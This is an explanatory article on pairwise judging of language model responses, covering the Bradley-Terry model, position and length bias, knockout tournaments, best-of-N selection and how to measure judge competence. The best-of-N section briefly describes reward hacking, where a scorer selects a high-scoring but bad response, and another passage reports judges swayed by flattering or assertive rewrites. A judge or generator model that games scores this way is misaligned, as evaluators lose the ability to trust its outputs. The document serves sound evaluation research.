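# Pairwise judging of language model responses: the Bradley-Terry model, judge competence and knockout tournaments

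## What pairwise judging is and what it is used for

Pairwise judging is a method for evaluating language model responses. A judge reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. The judge can be a person but is now often a language model, because using a model is quick and cheap.

One use of such verdicts is to pick out a right answer when a language model, asked the same question several times, gives some right answers and some wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem one time in five. Its user can have it write eight solutions and hope that at least one is right, but then has to find the right one without an answer key. The eight solutions are the candidates, and the model that wrote them is the generator. In a knockout tournament, a judge compares the candidates in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round until one is left. With eight candidates, there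 are four matches, then two, then a final.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analysed this scheme for N candidates and K verdicts per match. The majority verdict decides the match, and a coin toss settles a tie. They treat every solution as either correct or incorrect, which suits maths problems but is a poor fit for essays. This lets them define judge accuracy, q, exactly as the probability that a single verdict picks the correct candidate in a match between a correct and an incorrect one.

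*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example of a match between two solutions to a competition problem. The task is to count the ways of arranging the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, where each rotation counts as a different arrangement. Both solutions establish that 7 must sit between 1 and 2, and that the other four numbers then have four valid orders. One fixes the 7 in a single place and gets 8, while the other allows it in any of the seven places and gets the correct answer, 56. The first solution is easy to believe on its own, but the missing factor of seven is hard to overlook when the two are compared. Guan and Du used five judges for this match, each checking a different aspect. Four preferred the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked units, returned no preference.

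### Choosing an answer and ranking models

Pairwise verdicts are also used to rank whole models. Arena (2026), a company whose website collects people's votes between responses from unnamed models, reports more than 82 million votes. A leaderboard built from such votes does not depend on finding the better response to any particular prompt, because it averages the votes over many prompts or fits a Bradley-Terry model to them, which gives each language model a score that fits its record of wins and losses. When the judge is a language model, the evaluator can also save work by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, the "anchor" setting that *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines. Ten models then need nine comparisons per prompt instead of 45.

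A judge model can get many individual comparisons wrong and still rank systems accurately. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models decide again 4,000 Arena battles among nine systems. The judges agreed poorly with the human voters on individual battles. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Yet it favoured the same system as the voters in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where the human preference was clear. Part of the explanation is that one user's vote is itself a noisy label, so a low kappa may partly reflect noise in the votes. The rest is that scattered errors cancel when verdicts are averaged over a hundred or so prompts per pair.

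A judge's consistent bias does not average out. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of those 23 pairs, but only seven of those 14 conclusions were correct.

Someone choosing an answer to a single prompt can't average a judge's verdicts over many prompts, and a judge whose agreement figures look acceptable for ranking can be nearly useless for this choice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 within a single prompt. Picking the top-scored candidate captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts draw weak responses from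 every model, which lowers both the judge's scores and the reference labels. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help the judge distinguish between four responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 gave scores in this study, but pooled agreement between pairwise verdicts also combines differences between prompts with agreement within them.

Landesberg also ran a pilot with several samples from one generator, the situation closest to the eight maths solutions. The judge recovered 2.2% of the possible gain, which is not encouraging, though the figure could easily change because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

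### Why compare two responses instead of scoring each

One argument for pairwise judging is that people find it easier to compare two things than to judge one alone. Guan and Du give the example of an optometrist, who shows a patient two lenses and asks which is better, because hardly any patient could name the right prescription. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that errors in a wrong solution are often much easier to detect when a correct solution is beside it. Scoring each response alone looks simpler, however, and gives a number that can be interpreted without reference to the other response.

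Scoring also requires a consistent standard, and language models are poor at keeping to one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test in which 12 judge models scored each response ten times. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. Some gave average scores between 7 and 8 to responses that the preference data marked as rejected, which leaves little room to score good responses higher.

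Coarse scores produce many ties. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, its scores tied 59.8% of the time, but it declared a tie in 3.9% when it compared the same pairs directly. It recovered 21.1% of the possible gain with scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which make both methods look better. GPT-5 could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally. When the scores tied but the reference labels differed, direct comparison named a winner in nearly every pair, and 78.5% of those winners were correct.

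In other experiments, comparing responses worked less well than scoring them separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses to conversational prompts, rewrote the one the judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. Its preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses, and in about 9% when it scored them separately. In a second test, where the responses were equally good by design, the judge rated them as tied in 85–93% of cases when scoring and 2–7% when comparing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Average scores for the two responses were within 0.4 points of each other on a ten-point scale, but the judges still picked winners when comparing them directly, and often changed their pick when the comparison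 was repeated.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A comparison nearly always produces a winner, which recovers information that coarse scores lose when one response is better, but reflects chance or style when neither is. Choosing at random between two equally good answers does no harm. Choosing by style does harm when the confident, fluent answer is wrong, and the 35% figure is a reason to take that risk seriously, though the judges were open models of an older generation. Scores may also seem robust partly because they are insensitive, since the verdict of a scorer that gives most responses the same mark is hard to reverse.

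A judge's scores can disagree with its own pairwise comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases in which the response with the lower score wins the direct comparison. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists grading against a rubric, feedback to students and reward modelling as tasks that still need scores. A comparison can only identify the better of two responses, so if all eight solutions in a tournament are wrong, the winner will be wrong too.

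### What a comparison costs

A knockout among N candidates takes N − 1 matches, because each match removes one candidate. With K verdicts per match, it takes N calls to write the candidates and K(N − 1) calls to judge them, slightly under the bound of (K + 1)N that Chen and colleagues give. For eight candidates and one verdict per match, the total is 15 calls, compared with 16 for writing eight candidates and scoring each once.

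Counting calls is misleading, though, because the judge reads two solutions for each comparison and only one for each score. Many judges also have a position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or second, so Guan and Du run every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. The tournament therefore takes about four times as much input text as approving or rejecting each candidate alone if the solutions are long, and closer to twice as much if the prompt makes up most of the text. It is also slower, because the second round has to wait for the first, while all eight scores can run at the same time.

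A league compares each candidate with several or all of the others and chooses the one with the highest average win rate. A full league of eight takes 28 matches. Landesberg compared every pair among four candidates, counting tokens strictly, and found that this did worse than plain scoring, so the large gain on single pairs does not necessarily carry over to a league.

### Majority voting and best-of-N

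Majority voting needs no judge. The generator answers N times, and the most common final answer wins. This takes only the N calls, and it works whenever the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose the generator gets a problem right 20% of the time. If the other 80% of its attempts are spread over many different wrong answers, a large enough vote will pick the right answer. But if 30% of its attempts give the same wrong answer, a large vote will pick that one.

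Chen and colleagues describe a generator that gives the correct answer with probability 45% and one wrong answer with probability 46%. In a small sample, majority voting may still pick the correct answer by luck. As the number of samples grows, its chance of success falls towards zero, even though the generator is right almost half the time. Majority voting also requires answers that can be grouped, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It does not work for essays, because no two are the same.

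In best-of-N, a generator writes N candidate responses, a scorer rates each one, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. The scorer is usually a reward model, which is trained to give each response a number for its quality. If the scorer never made mistakes, this method would fail only when all N candidates were wrong. But real scorers do make mistakes, and accuracy often rises at first and then falls as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which the chosen response scores well but is bad.

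Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out why. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. With few candidates the averages matter most, and a reasonable scorer gives correct responses a higher average. With many candidates the extremes take over. If the scores of incorrect responses are more spread out, sooner or later one of them lands above everything else. For scores with normal distributions, the incorrect side catches up at roughly

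n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and incorrect responses and σ_c and σ_w their standard deviations. The formula applies when μ_c is above μ_w and σ_w above σ_c, and it gives a scale, not the exact peak. It is very sensitive to the spread. With a difference in means of 1 and a difference in standard deviations of 0.3, n* is about 260; raise the second difference to 0.4 and it drops to about 23.

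This condition occurs in practice. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, and found that correct responses had the higher mean score but incorrect ones often had the larger variance. Comparing responses doesn't fully prevent the problem either, as Chen and colleagues concede that an incorrect solution with an unusually high win rate could make their league fail in a similar way.

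### A running example

If eight candidates for one problem are each correct with probability 0.2, independently of the others, then the correct share before any match, p_0, is 0.2. This is also the probability that a candidate picked at random is correct. At least one of the eight is correct with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. No selection method can pick a correct candidate more often than that, because in the other 17% of cases all eight are wrong.

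The eight candidates enter a knockout tournament with one verdict per match. The verdict affects whether a correct candidate advances only when a correct candidate meets an incorrect one. In these mixed matches, the judge picks the correct candidate with probability q, which for simplicity is the same for every mixed pair. The four available judges have q values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

Even the third judge gets two out of five mixed matches wrong, and a candidate must win three matches in a row to win the tournament. It is therefore not obvious for which of the four judges the winner is more likely to be correct than a candidate picked at random.

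## Modelling the probability that one response beats another

A judge may give different verdicts when it compares the same two responses twice, so a model of its verdicts should predict the win probability, which is the probability that the judge prefers one given candidate response to another. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, each with its own win probability. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each candidate one number and calculates all 28 win probabilities from these eight numbers.

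In the ratio form of the model, each candidate i has a positive strength π_i, and

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A candidate with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times in four. If the score s_i is the natural logarithm of π_i, the same formula takes its logistic form,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))),

which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

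Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, apparently without knowing of his work. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from his choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Critics object that this fails when some options are near-copies of each other, but the objection has little force when a judge only ever sees two candidates at a time.

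### Score gaps, odds and Elo points

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under the model they equal π_i/π_j, and their logarithm is the score gap s_i − s_j. A candidate that wins 7 times in 10 has odds of 7/3, so its score is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 higher than its opponent's.

The Elo system, used in chess, expresses the same gap as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning, so a response that wins 7 times in 10 is 147 points ahead. One unit of score is about 174 Elo points.

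| Win probability | Odds | Score gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 241 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

The closer a win probability is to 0% or 100%, the more Elo points it takes to change it by a given amount. Moving from 50% to 60% takes 70 points, and moving from 90% to 99% takes more than 400.

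### Deriving the formula from noisy readings of quality

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive the formula. The most natural one for a judge starts from an idea that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In each comparison, the judge gets a reading of each candidate's quality, equal to the candidate's score plus a random error, and prefers the candidate with the higher reading. The errors are independent and drawn anew for each comparison.

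Suppose the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that candidate j's reading falls below some value x is then exp(−π_j e^(−x)), and the density of candidate i's reading at x is π_i e^(−x) exp(−π_i e^(−x)). Candidate i wins if its reading is x and j's is lower, so its win probability is the product of these two expressions, integrated over all x:

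P(i beats j) = ∫ π_i e^(−x) exp(−(π_i + π_j) e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of π_i exp(−(π_i + π_j) t) from zero to infinity, which is π_i/(π_i + π_j).

Thurstone assumed normal errors. If each error has standard deviation σ, the win probability becomes Φ((s_i − s_j)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distribution of a reading tends towards the normal if the reading is the average of many small impressions, and typically towards the Gumbel if it is the largest of them. We don't know which description fits a language model judge better, but the choice rarely matters because the two models usually give very similar fits.

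### Testing the model with three candidates

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, score gaps add, so odds multiply. The predicted odds that A beats C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58, or about 84%.

Hamilton and colleagues use an argument from Thomas Jech that gives the same number without any scores. In it, A and C are compared only through B. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability 0.49. C wins if both verdicts go the other way, which has probability 0.09. Any other combination leaves the contest unsettled. A therefore wins 49 of every 58 settled contests.

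Thurstone's version predicts 85% for the same pair, and telling the two predictions apart would take thousands of verdicts. The predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. If both observed win probabilities are 90%, C's chance of an upset against A is 1.2% under Bradley-Terry and 0.5% under Thurstone.

If A actually beats C only 75% of the time, the ranking A, B, C still makes sense, but the odds are 3 instead of 5.4, and no three scores reproduce all three probabilities. A 60% win rate would be worse, because A would then beat C less often than it beats B, even though C is the weaker opponent. That breaks strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, i beats k with at least the larger of those two probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this property holds in every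 model of the same general kind, including Thurstone's, so a different curve would not help. If A beat C less than half the time, the preferences would form a cycle and no ranking could represent them.

Sampling error can make results appear to contradict the model. With 100 verdicts per pair, 75 wins for A over C is only about 1.5 standard errors from the prediction, after accounting for the uncertainty in the two 70% figures. Sixty wins would be about 3.5 standard errors away, which is hard to attribute to chance. A cycle among three single verdicts proves nothing, since the model predicts one about 15% of the time with these win probabilities.

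A real discrepancy may mean that the judge applies different standards to different pairs, for instance rewarding correctness when two solutions disagree and clarity when they agree. It can also come from pooling results across prompts. Suppose three language models, A, B and C, are equally good on half the prompts, while on the other half A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Across all prompts, A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A beats C on 50% of the first set of prompts and 98.8% of the second, an average of 74%. These pooled figures fail the test even though the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly on every prompt.

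### Fitting scores to verdicts

The evaluator has only a list of verdicts and must estimate the scores from it. Maximum likelihood estimation does this by choosing the scores that make those verdicts most probable. Suppose a judge compares each pair of three candidates, A, B and C, ten times. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2.

1. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each verdict. Multiplying these 30 probabilities gives the likelihood, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.
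2. Raising one candidate's score slightly changes this sum at a rate equal to the candidate's actual wins minus the wins the scores predict. At the maximum, every candidate has exactly as many predicted wins as actual ones.
3. No general formula solves these equations directly, so a program starts with equal strengths and improves them in rounds. Zermelo's rule sets each new strength π_i to the candidate's total wins divided by the sum of n_ij/(π_i + π_j) over its opponents, where n_ij is the number of verdicts on that pair.

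In the example, A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. If every strength starts at 1, each denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, and the first round gives strengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The second gives 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43. After more rounds, and after rescaling so that B's strength is 1, they settle at 2.13, 1 and 0.47. The scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The fitted win probabilities are 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C. A's predicted wins are 6.8 against B and 8.2 against C, which add up to the 15 it actually won.

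Zermelo's rule can be slow. Mark Newman's 2023 rearrangement of it usually needs far fewer rounds, but Fang and colleagues warn that the rearranged version can fail to converge if the program updates all the strengths at once instead of one after another.

Since the fit only matches win totals, it ranks candidates in the same order as counting wins when every candidate has met every other equally often. The model is useful when candidates have faced different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating strong ones.

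Elo ratings come from a version of the same calculation that takes less computation. After each match, the winner's rating rises by a fixed step size multiplied by one minus its predicted win probability, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. A favourite with a 70% chance of winning gains 0.3 of a step if it wins and drops 0.7 of a step if it loses. The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, unlike those from a maximum likelihood fit.

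### Only differences between scores have meaning

Adding 5 to every score leaves every win probability unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the scores' absolute level. Software sets this level by convention, either by making the scores add up to zero or by setting one candidate's score to zero. Eight wrong solutions can therefore receive exactly the same scores as eight right ones. If nothing connects the fits for two problems, a score of 1.2 on one can't be meaningfully compared with a score of 0.3 on the other.

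Lester Ford proved in 1957 that even the differences have a unique finite estimate only if, however the candidates are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If the groups never met, the data can't be used to estimate the gap between them. If they met but one group won every time, a larger gap always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit.

### The infinite score of an undefeated candidate

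A knockout tournament with one verdict per match always fails Ford's condition. The winner of an eight-candidate bracket has three wins and no losses, so raising its score makes those wins more probable and no other verdict less probable, and its best-fitting score is infinite. Each of the seven losers lost exactly once, to a candidate it never beat, so the fit can push the score gap in all seven matches towards infinity until it predicts every verdict with near certainty. The seven verdicts contain no evidence of how often the judge would decide the other way.

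More verdicts per match help only if some of them disagree. If every match ends 2–1, the gap between the two responses' scores in each match is ln 2, or 0.69, and all the scores are finite. A single 3–0 match makes the gap between the two parts of the bracket it joins infinite again. A judge that repeats itself will produce many 3–0 matches. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini reversed only 8% of its verdicts on repetition, even at temperature 1, a setting that makes the model's output fairly random.

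The usual remedy is to penalise large scores by maximising the log-likelihood minus (λ/2) times the sum of squared scores, which always has a finite solution when λ is positive. But the estimated win probabilities then depend largely on the choice of λ. In the eight-candidate bracket with one verdict per match, the same seven verdicts give the champion a 63% chance of beating the runner-up in a rematch when λ = 1, and an 83% chance when λ = 0.1. The champion comes first either way, so the fit is no use to someone who only wants the winner. Finding out how far to trust the winner requires more data, because the penalty adds only an assumption.

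Pooling comparisons across prompts solves the problem of infinite scores when the same competitors appear on many prompts. A language model that is undefeated on one prompt usually loses on another, so its score becomes finite with enough prompts. Pooling can't help eight solutions to one maths problem in this way, because they are never compared with solutions to other problems. It can still help indirectly if one function scores all responses based on their text. Developers train reward models this way, fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which a neural network calculates each score, so that verdicts on old prompts inform the scores of new responses.

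### Ties

The basic model does not allow ties, but many judges can declare one. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, which leaves the fitting procedure unchanged. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) does this with a language model judge that compares the work of rival agent systems. The drawback is that a judge that always declares a tie between two candidates produces the same data as one that splits its verdicts evenly between them.

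Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps these cases apart by giving ties a probability of their own:

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j)).

The parameter ν measures how readily the judge declares ties. With ν = 1, equal candidates tie a third of the time, and candidates with strengths of 9 and 1 tie 23% of the time. When there is no tie, the odds that i beats j are still π_i to π_j. Counting a tie as half a win for each candidate is usually good enough for choosing the best one, but Davidson's version is worth the extra work for predicting how often matches will end in a tie.

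### A term for presentation order

Position bias requires one more number. If β is the judge's preference for whichever response comes first, the log-odds that the first response wins become

s_first − s_second + β.

If two responses are equally good, the judge picks the one shown first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)). To estimate β, the evaluator has to vary the order of the responses and record which came first, because a table of only winners and losers doesn't include the order.

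Both the size and direction of β vary greatly between judges. Xu and colleagues fitted it for 15 language models and got values from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, which means picking the first of two equal answers about 8% of the time, to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong judge, had a β of 1.36, which means picking the first about 80% of the time, yet it identified all five of the best answers in a pool of 30. Though this is only one pool, it illustrates that a judge with a large position bias can still rank well if it sees every pair in both orders.

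The common alternative to fitting β is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops the bias from favouring either response, but it also shrinks the score gaps. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time (β = ln 9), a response that would win 70% of the time without the bias wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 21% when it comes second. The average is 58%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.32 instead of 0.85.

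Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the general rule that averaging multiplies the gap between responses of similar quality by about 1 − D². Here D is the probability of picking the first of two equal responses minus the probability of picking the second. In the example, D is 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. To test the rule, they estimated D on one set of prompts and measured the shrinkage on another. For the 15 judges where this comparison was possible, the observed shrinkage was on average within about 3% of the prediction.

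Shrinkage alone does not change which of two candidates comes out ahead, so averaging is safe for picking a winner. But shrinkage makes a judge look less decisive about quality than it is, which matters when the evaluator combines several judges or measures a judge's competence by the slope relating its verdicts to quality. Across four datasets, adding position terms for each judge reduced prediction error (log loss) on unseen verdicts by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, one of the four, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes.

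### Verdicts given as probabilities

A language model judge can also report a probability, such as 0.9 that A is better, which is usually taken from the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how to use these numbers in what they call the soft Bradley-Terry model. A verdict of 0.9 counts as nine tenths of a win for A and one tenth for B, and the rest of the fit is unchanged. To deal with position bias, they first average the probabilities from the two orders. If the judge gives A 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the soft verdict is 0.65, whereas a hard fit would record a win for A.

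Soft verdicts keep more information, and they give finite scores even in a single bracket, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. A final decided at 0.65 implies a score gap of 0.62 between the finalists. This relies on the substantial assumption that the judge's stated confidence can be treated as a win rate. If the probabilities are all overconfident in the same way but otherwise agree with a single set of scores, the gaps change size but the ranking stays the same. But judges' probabilities are often inconsistent with each other, and the fitted scores are then a compromise between conflicting magnitudes. Qian and colleagues found that hard verdicts sometimes gave better rankings for this reason when they used one judge at a time. With several judges, an extra parameter can allow for differences in their reliability.

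### What the model assumes

All these versions place the candidates on a single scale, so they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For eight candidates, the basic model describes 28 win probabilities with seven free parameters. Having so few parameters lets it predict matches that never took place, but also prevents it from representing a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The fit also treats the verdicts as independent, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes of the standard method. This is reasonable for repeated verdicts on one pair, if the only aim is to estimate how often the judge prefers one of those two responses. It is wrong when the scores belong to language models and several verdicts come from each prompt. Ten verdicts on one prompt are all affected by that prompt's peculiarities, so they provide less information about the two models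 than one verdict on each of ten prompts. Ignoring this makes the results look more certain than they are. Liu and colleagues therefore treat each prompt's verdicts as one cluster when calculating confidence intervals, and in simulations their 95% intervals contained the true value 94.4–95.2% of the time.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the scores describe what the judge prefers, which may not be what is true or good. Suppose a judge likes long answers. A model that gives a long answer a high score and assumes no length bias can predict the same verdicts as one that gives it a lower score and adds a bonus for length. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can never distinguish these models when each answer has its own score and a fixed length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the assumed bias did not change how well the model fitted, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons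 did not help. Position bias can be estimated separately from the scores because the same answer can appear first or second. Length bias can be too, if the judge sees the same content in a short and a long version or if some trusted labels are available.

The four judges in the running example fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, provided that each is indifferent between two correct or two incorrect candidates. All the correct candidates then share one score and all the incorrect ones share another. The correct score minus the incorrect score is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.39 for q = 0.8, 0.41 for q = 0.6, 0 for q = 0.5 and −0.41 for q = 0.4. The verdicts of the judge with q = 0.4 would pass the three-candidate test and every other consistency check, but the fitted scores would rank the incorrect candidates above the correct ones.

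## Deciding whether a judge is competent

A judge with an accuracy of 0.4 can pass every consistency check, so a test of competence has to compare verdicts with the truth. Competence has three common definitions, and a judge can meet one while failing another on the problem a user cares about.

### Three definitions of competence

A judge is competent on average if it picks the correct candidate in more than half of a large collection of mixed pairs from many problems. Benchmark figures measure this average competence. A judge with an accuracy of 0.8 on two thirds of problems and 0.4 on the rest averages 0.67, so it is competent on average but does worse than chance on a third of problems.

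Competence on every pair is a much stricter requirement. Chen and colleagues use it in Assumption 2.1, on which they base their proof that a large enough knockout almost always ends with a correct answer. The assumption has two conditions. The generator must have a probability above zero of writing a correct solution, and when the judge compares any correct solution with any incorrect one, a single verdict must pick the correct one with probability at least p_comp, where p_comp is above 0.5 and is the same for every such pair. Both conditions apply to a single problem, so a benchmark average can't establish them.

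A single bad pair can make Assumption 2.1 false. Two correct and six incorrect candidates form 12 mixed pairs. If the judge has an accuracy of 0.9 on 11 of them and 0.4 on the last, its average for the problem is 0.86, but the assumption is false. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the assumption restrictive, and their league instead uses average win rates, which can tolerate some reversed pairs. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so a knockout can still succeed when it is false. An evaluator can usually estimate the judge's accuracy averaged over the mixed pairs of one problem, which lies between the two definitions.

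The other approach treats quality as a matter of degree and defines competence as a positive slope b in

P(judge picks i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(quality_i − quality_j))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each score replaced by b times quality. The evaluator has to measure quality independently of the judge, for example with expert marks. A judge with b = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative b tends to prefer the worse response. A judge with a larger b can reliably detect smaller differences in quality. This definition also works for essays, because it doesn't require responses to be classed as correct or incorrect.

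### When a positive slope is enough

A positive slope b implies competence on every pair if each correct candidate is better than each incorrect one by at least some positive gap g. The win probability rises with the difference in quality, so the judge's accuracy on any mixed pair is at least 1/(1 + exp(−bg)), which is above one half. With b = 1 and g = 0.4, this lower bound is 0.60, so Chen and colleagues' p_comp can be 0.60.

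The minimum gap is necessary because Assumption 2.1 requires accuracy on every pair to be at least some fixed number above one half. If some correct solutions are barely better than some incorrect ones, accuracy on those pairs can be arbitrarily close to one half. For example, at b = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives an accuracy of only 0.525.

How quality is measured also matters. Suppose the evaluator gives higher marks for clear writing, so that a terse correct proof gets 2.0 and a well-written wrong one gets 2.3. A judge with b = 1 then picks the correct proof only 43% of the time. A judge with a positive slope can therefore be good at detecting quality as the marks define it but unreliable for picking right answers.

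The converse is false. A judge could have an accuracy of 0.9 on a pair with a small gap and 0.6 on a pair with a large one. These accuracies satisfy Assumption 2.1, but no single slope fits both. A slope fitted to verdicts from many problems is again an average, so it can be positive overall even if the slope is negative on some problems.

### Why verdicts alone cannot show competence

Suppose someone reverses every verdict a judge has given. If i beat j under the old verdicts, the old fit gave that result the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))). Under the new verdicts j beat i, and if every score changes sign, the model gives this result the probability

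1 / (1 + exp(−(−s_j + s_i))),

which is the same number. So the reversed verdicts have exactly the same likelihood as the originals.

An evaluator who knows only the verdicts can't tell whether a judge reliably prefers better answers or worse ones. In the earlier example, where a judge compared three candidates ten times per pair, A, B and C had 15, 10 and 5 wins and scores of 0.76, 0 and −0.76, and the log-likelihood of the fit was −17.25. If every verdict is reversed, the win totals become 5, 10 and 15 and the scores become −0.76, 0 and 0.76, but the log-likelihood is still −17.25. The penalty on large scores is also unchanged, because it depends on their squares. In the slope formula, the equivalent change is to reverse the signs of both b and all the qualities.

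Several popular measures of a judge's reliability have this weakness. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how often some of them repeated their own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but also the largest position bias and one of the three lowest scores on a test of correctness. Transitivity has the same weakness. Guan and Du found that 89–98% of candidate triples were transitive, depending on the model and the aspect it was checking. Coin tosses would produce only 75%, so the preferences have some structure, but a judge that always preferred the wrong answer would get the same percentage as one that always preferred the right answer.

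Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of frontier judges from different providers had a mean correlation of 0.42 on the RewardBench benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges. Adding a second judge from another company therefore gives little protection against the first judge's mistakes.

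An evaluator needs labels or an assumption to tell whether a judge tends to pick the better response or the worse one. One possible assumption is that most judges on a panel do better than chance. Labels are safer, and very few are enough if the judge's accuracy is far from chance. A judge with an accuracy of 0.8 gets at least three of five independent labelled pairs right 94% of the time. But labels on one problem show the judge's tendency only for that problem, since the same judge may tend to pick the better response on a geometry problem and the worse one on a probability problem.

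### Measuring a judge's accuracy

An evaluator who has some problems with known answers can measure accuracy in five steps.

1. Generate candidates with the same generator, prompt and settings as in the intended tournament.
2. Label every candidate correct or incorrect, and form mixed pairs.
3. Show each pair to the judge in both orders.
4. Calculate accuracy separately for each problem before averaging.
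5. Give more weight to pairs whose members tend to survive to the late rounds.

Candidates from another generator may contain very different mistakes. Evaluators also have to deliberately select mixed pairs, which have one correct and one incorrect candidate. If a fifth of candidates are correct, only 32% of random pairs are mixed, and the other 68% provide no information about the judge's accuracy.

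Separate figures for each problem prevent good results on easy pairs from hiding problems where the judge does badly. They also prevent problems with more mixed pairs, meaning pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate, from counting more. If four of eight candidates are correct, they form 16 mixed pairs, but if only one is correct, they form seven. A pooled average therefore gives the problem of medium difficulty more than twice the weight of the harder one, even though choosing well matters most on the harder problem.

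The late-round weighting comes from Chen and colleagues, who estimated p_comp for each problem from the mixed matches of an actual knockout. Early matches can make the estimate too low, if a correct but badly argued solution loses to an incorrect one, or too high, if an incorrect solution is so poor that it would lose to anything. The candidates that survive are stronger, and the result of the knockout depends on how the judge compares them.

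Suppose that ten tournaments on one problem produce 30 mixed matches in the first round, 12 in the semifinals and five in the finals. The judge gets 21, six and one of them right. Its unweighted accuracy is 28 out of 47, or 60%. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 for the three rounds, it is 37 out of 74, or 50%. This judge can eliminate poor wrong answers but not good ones. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, as these 47 matches then give only about as much precision as 35 equally weighted ones.

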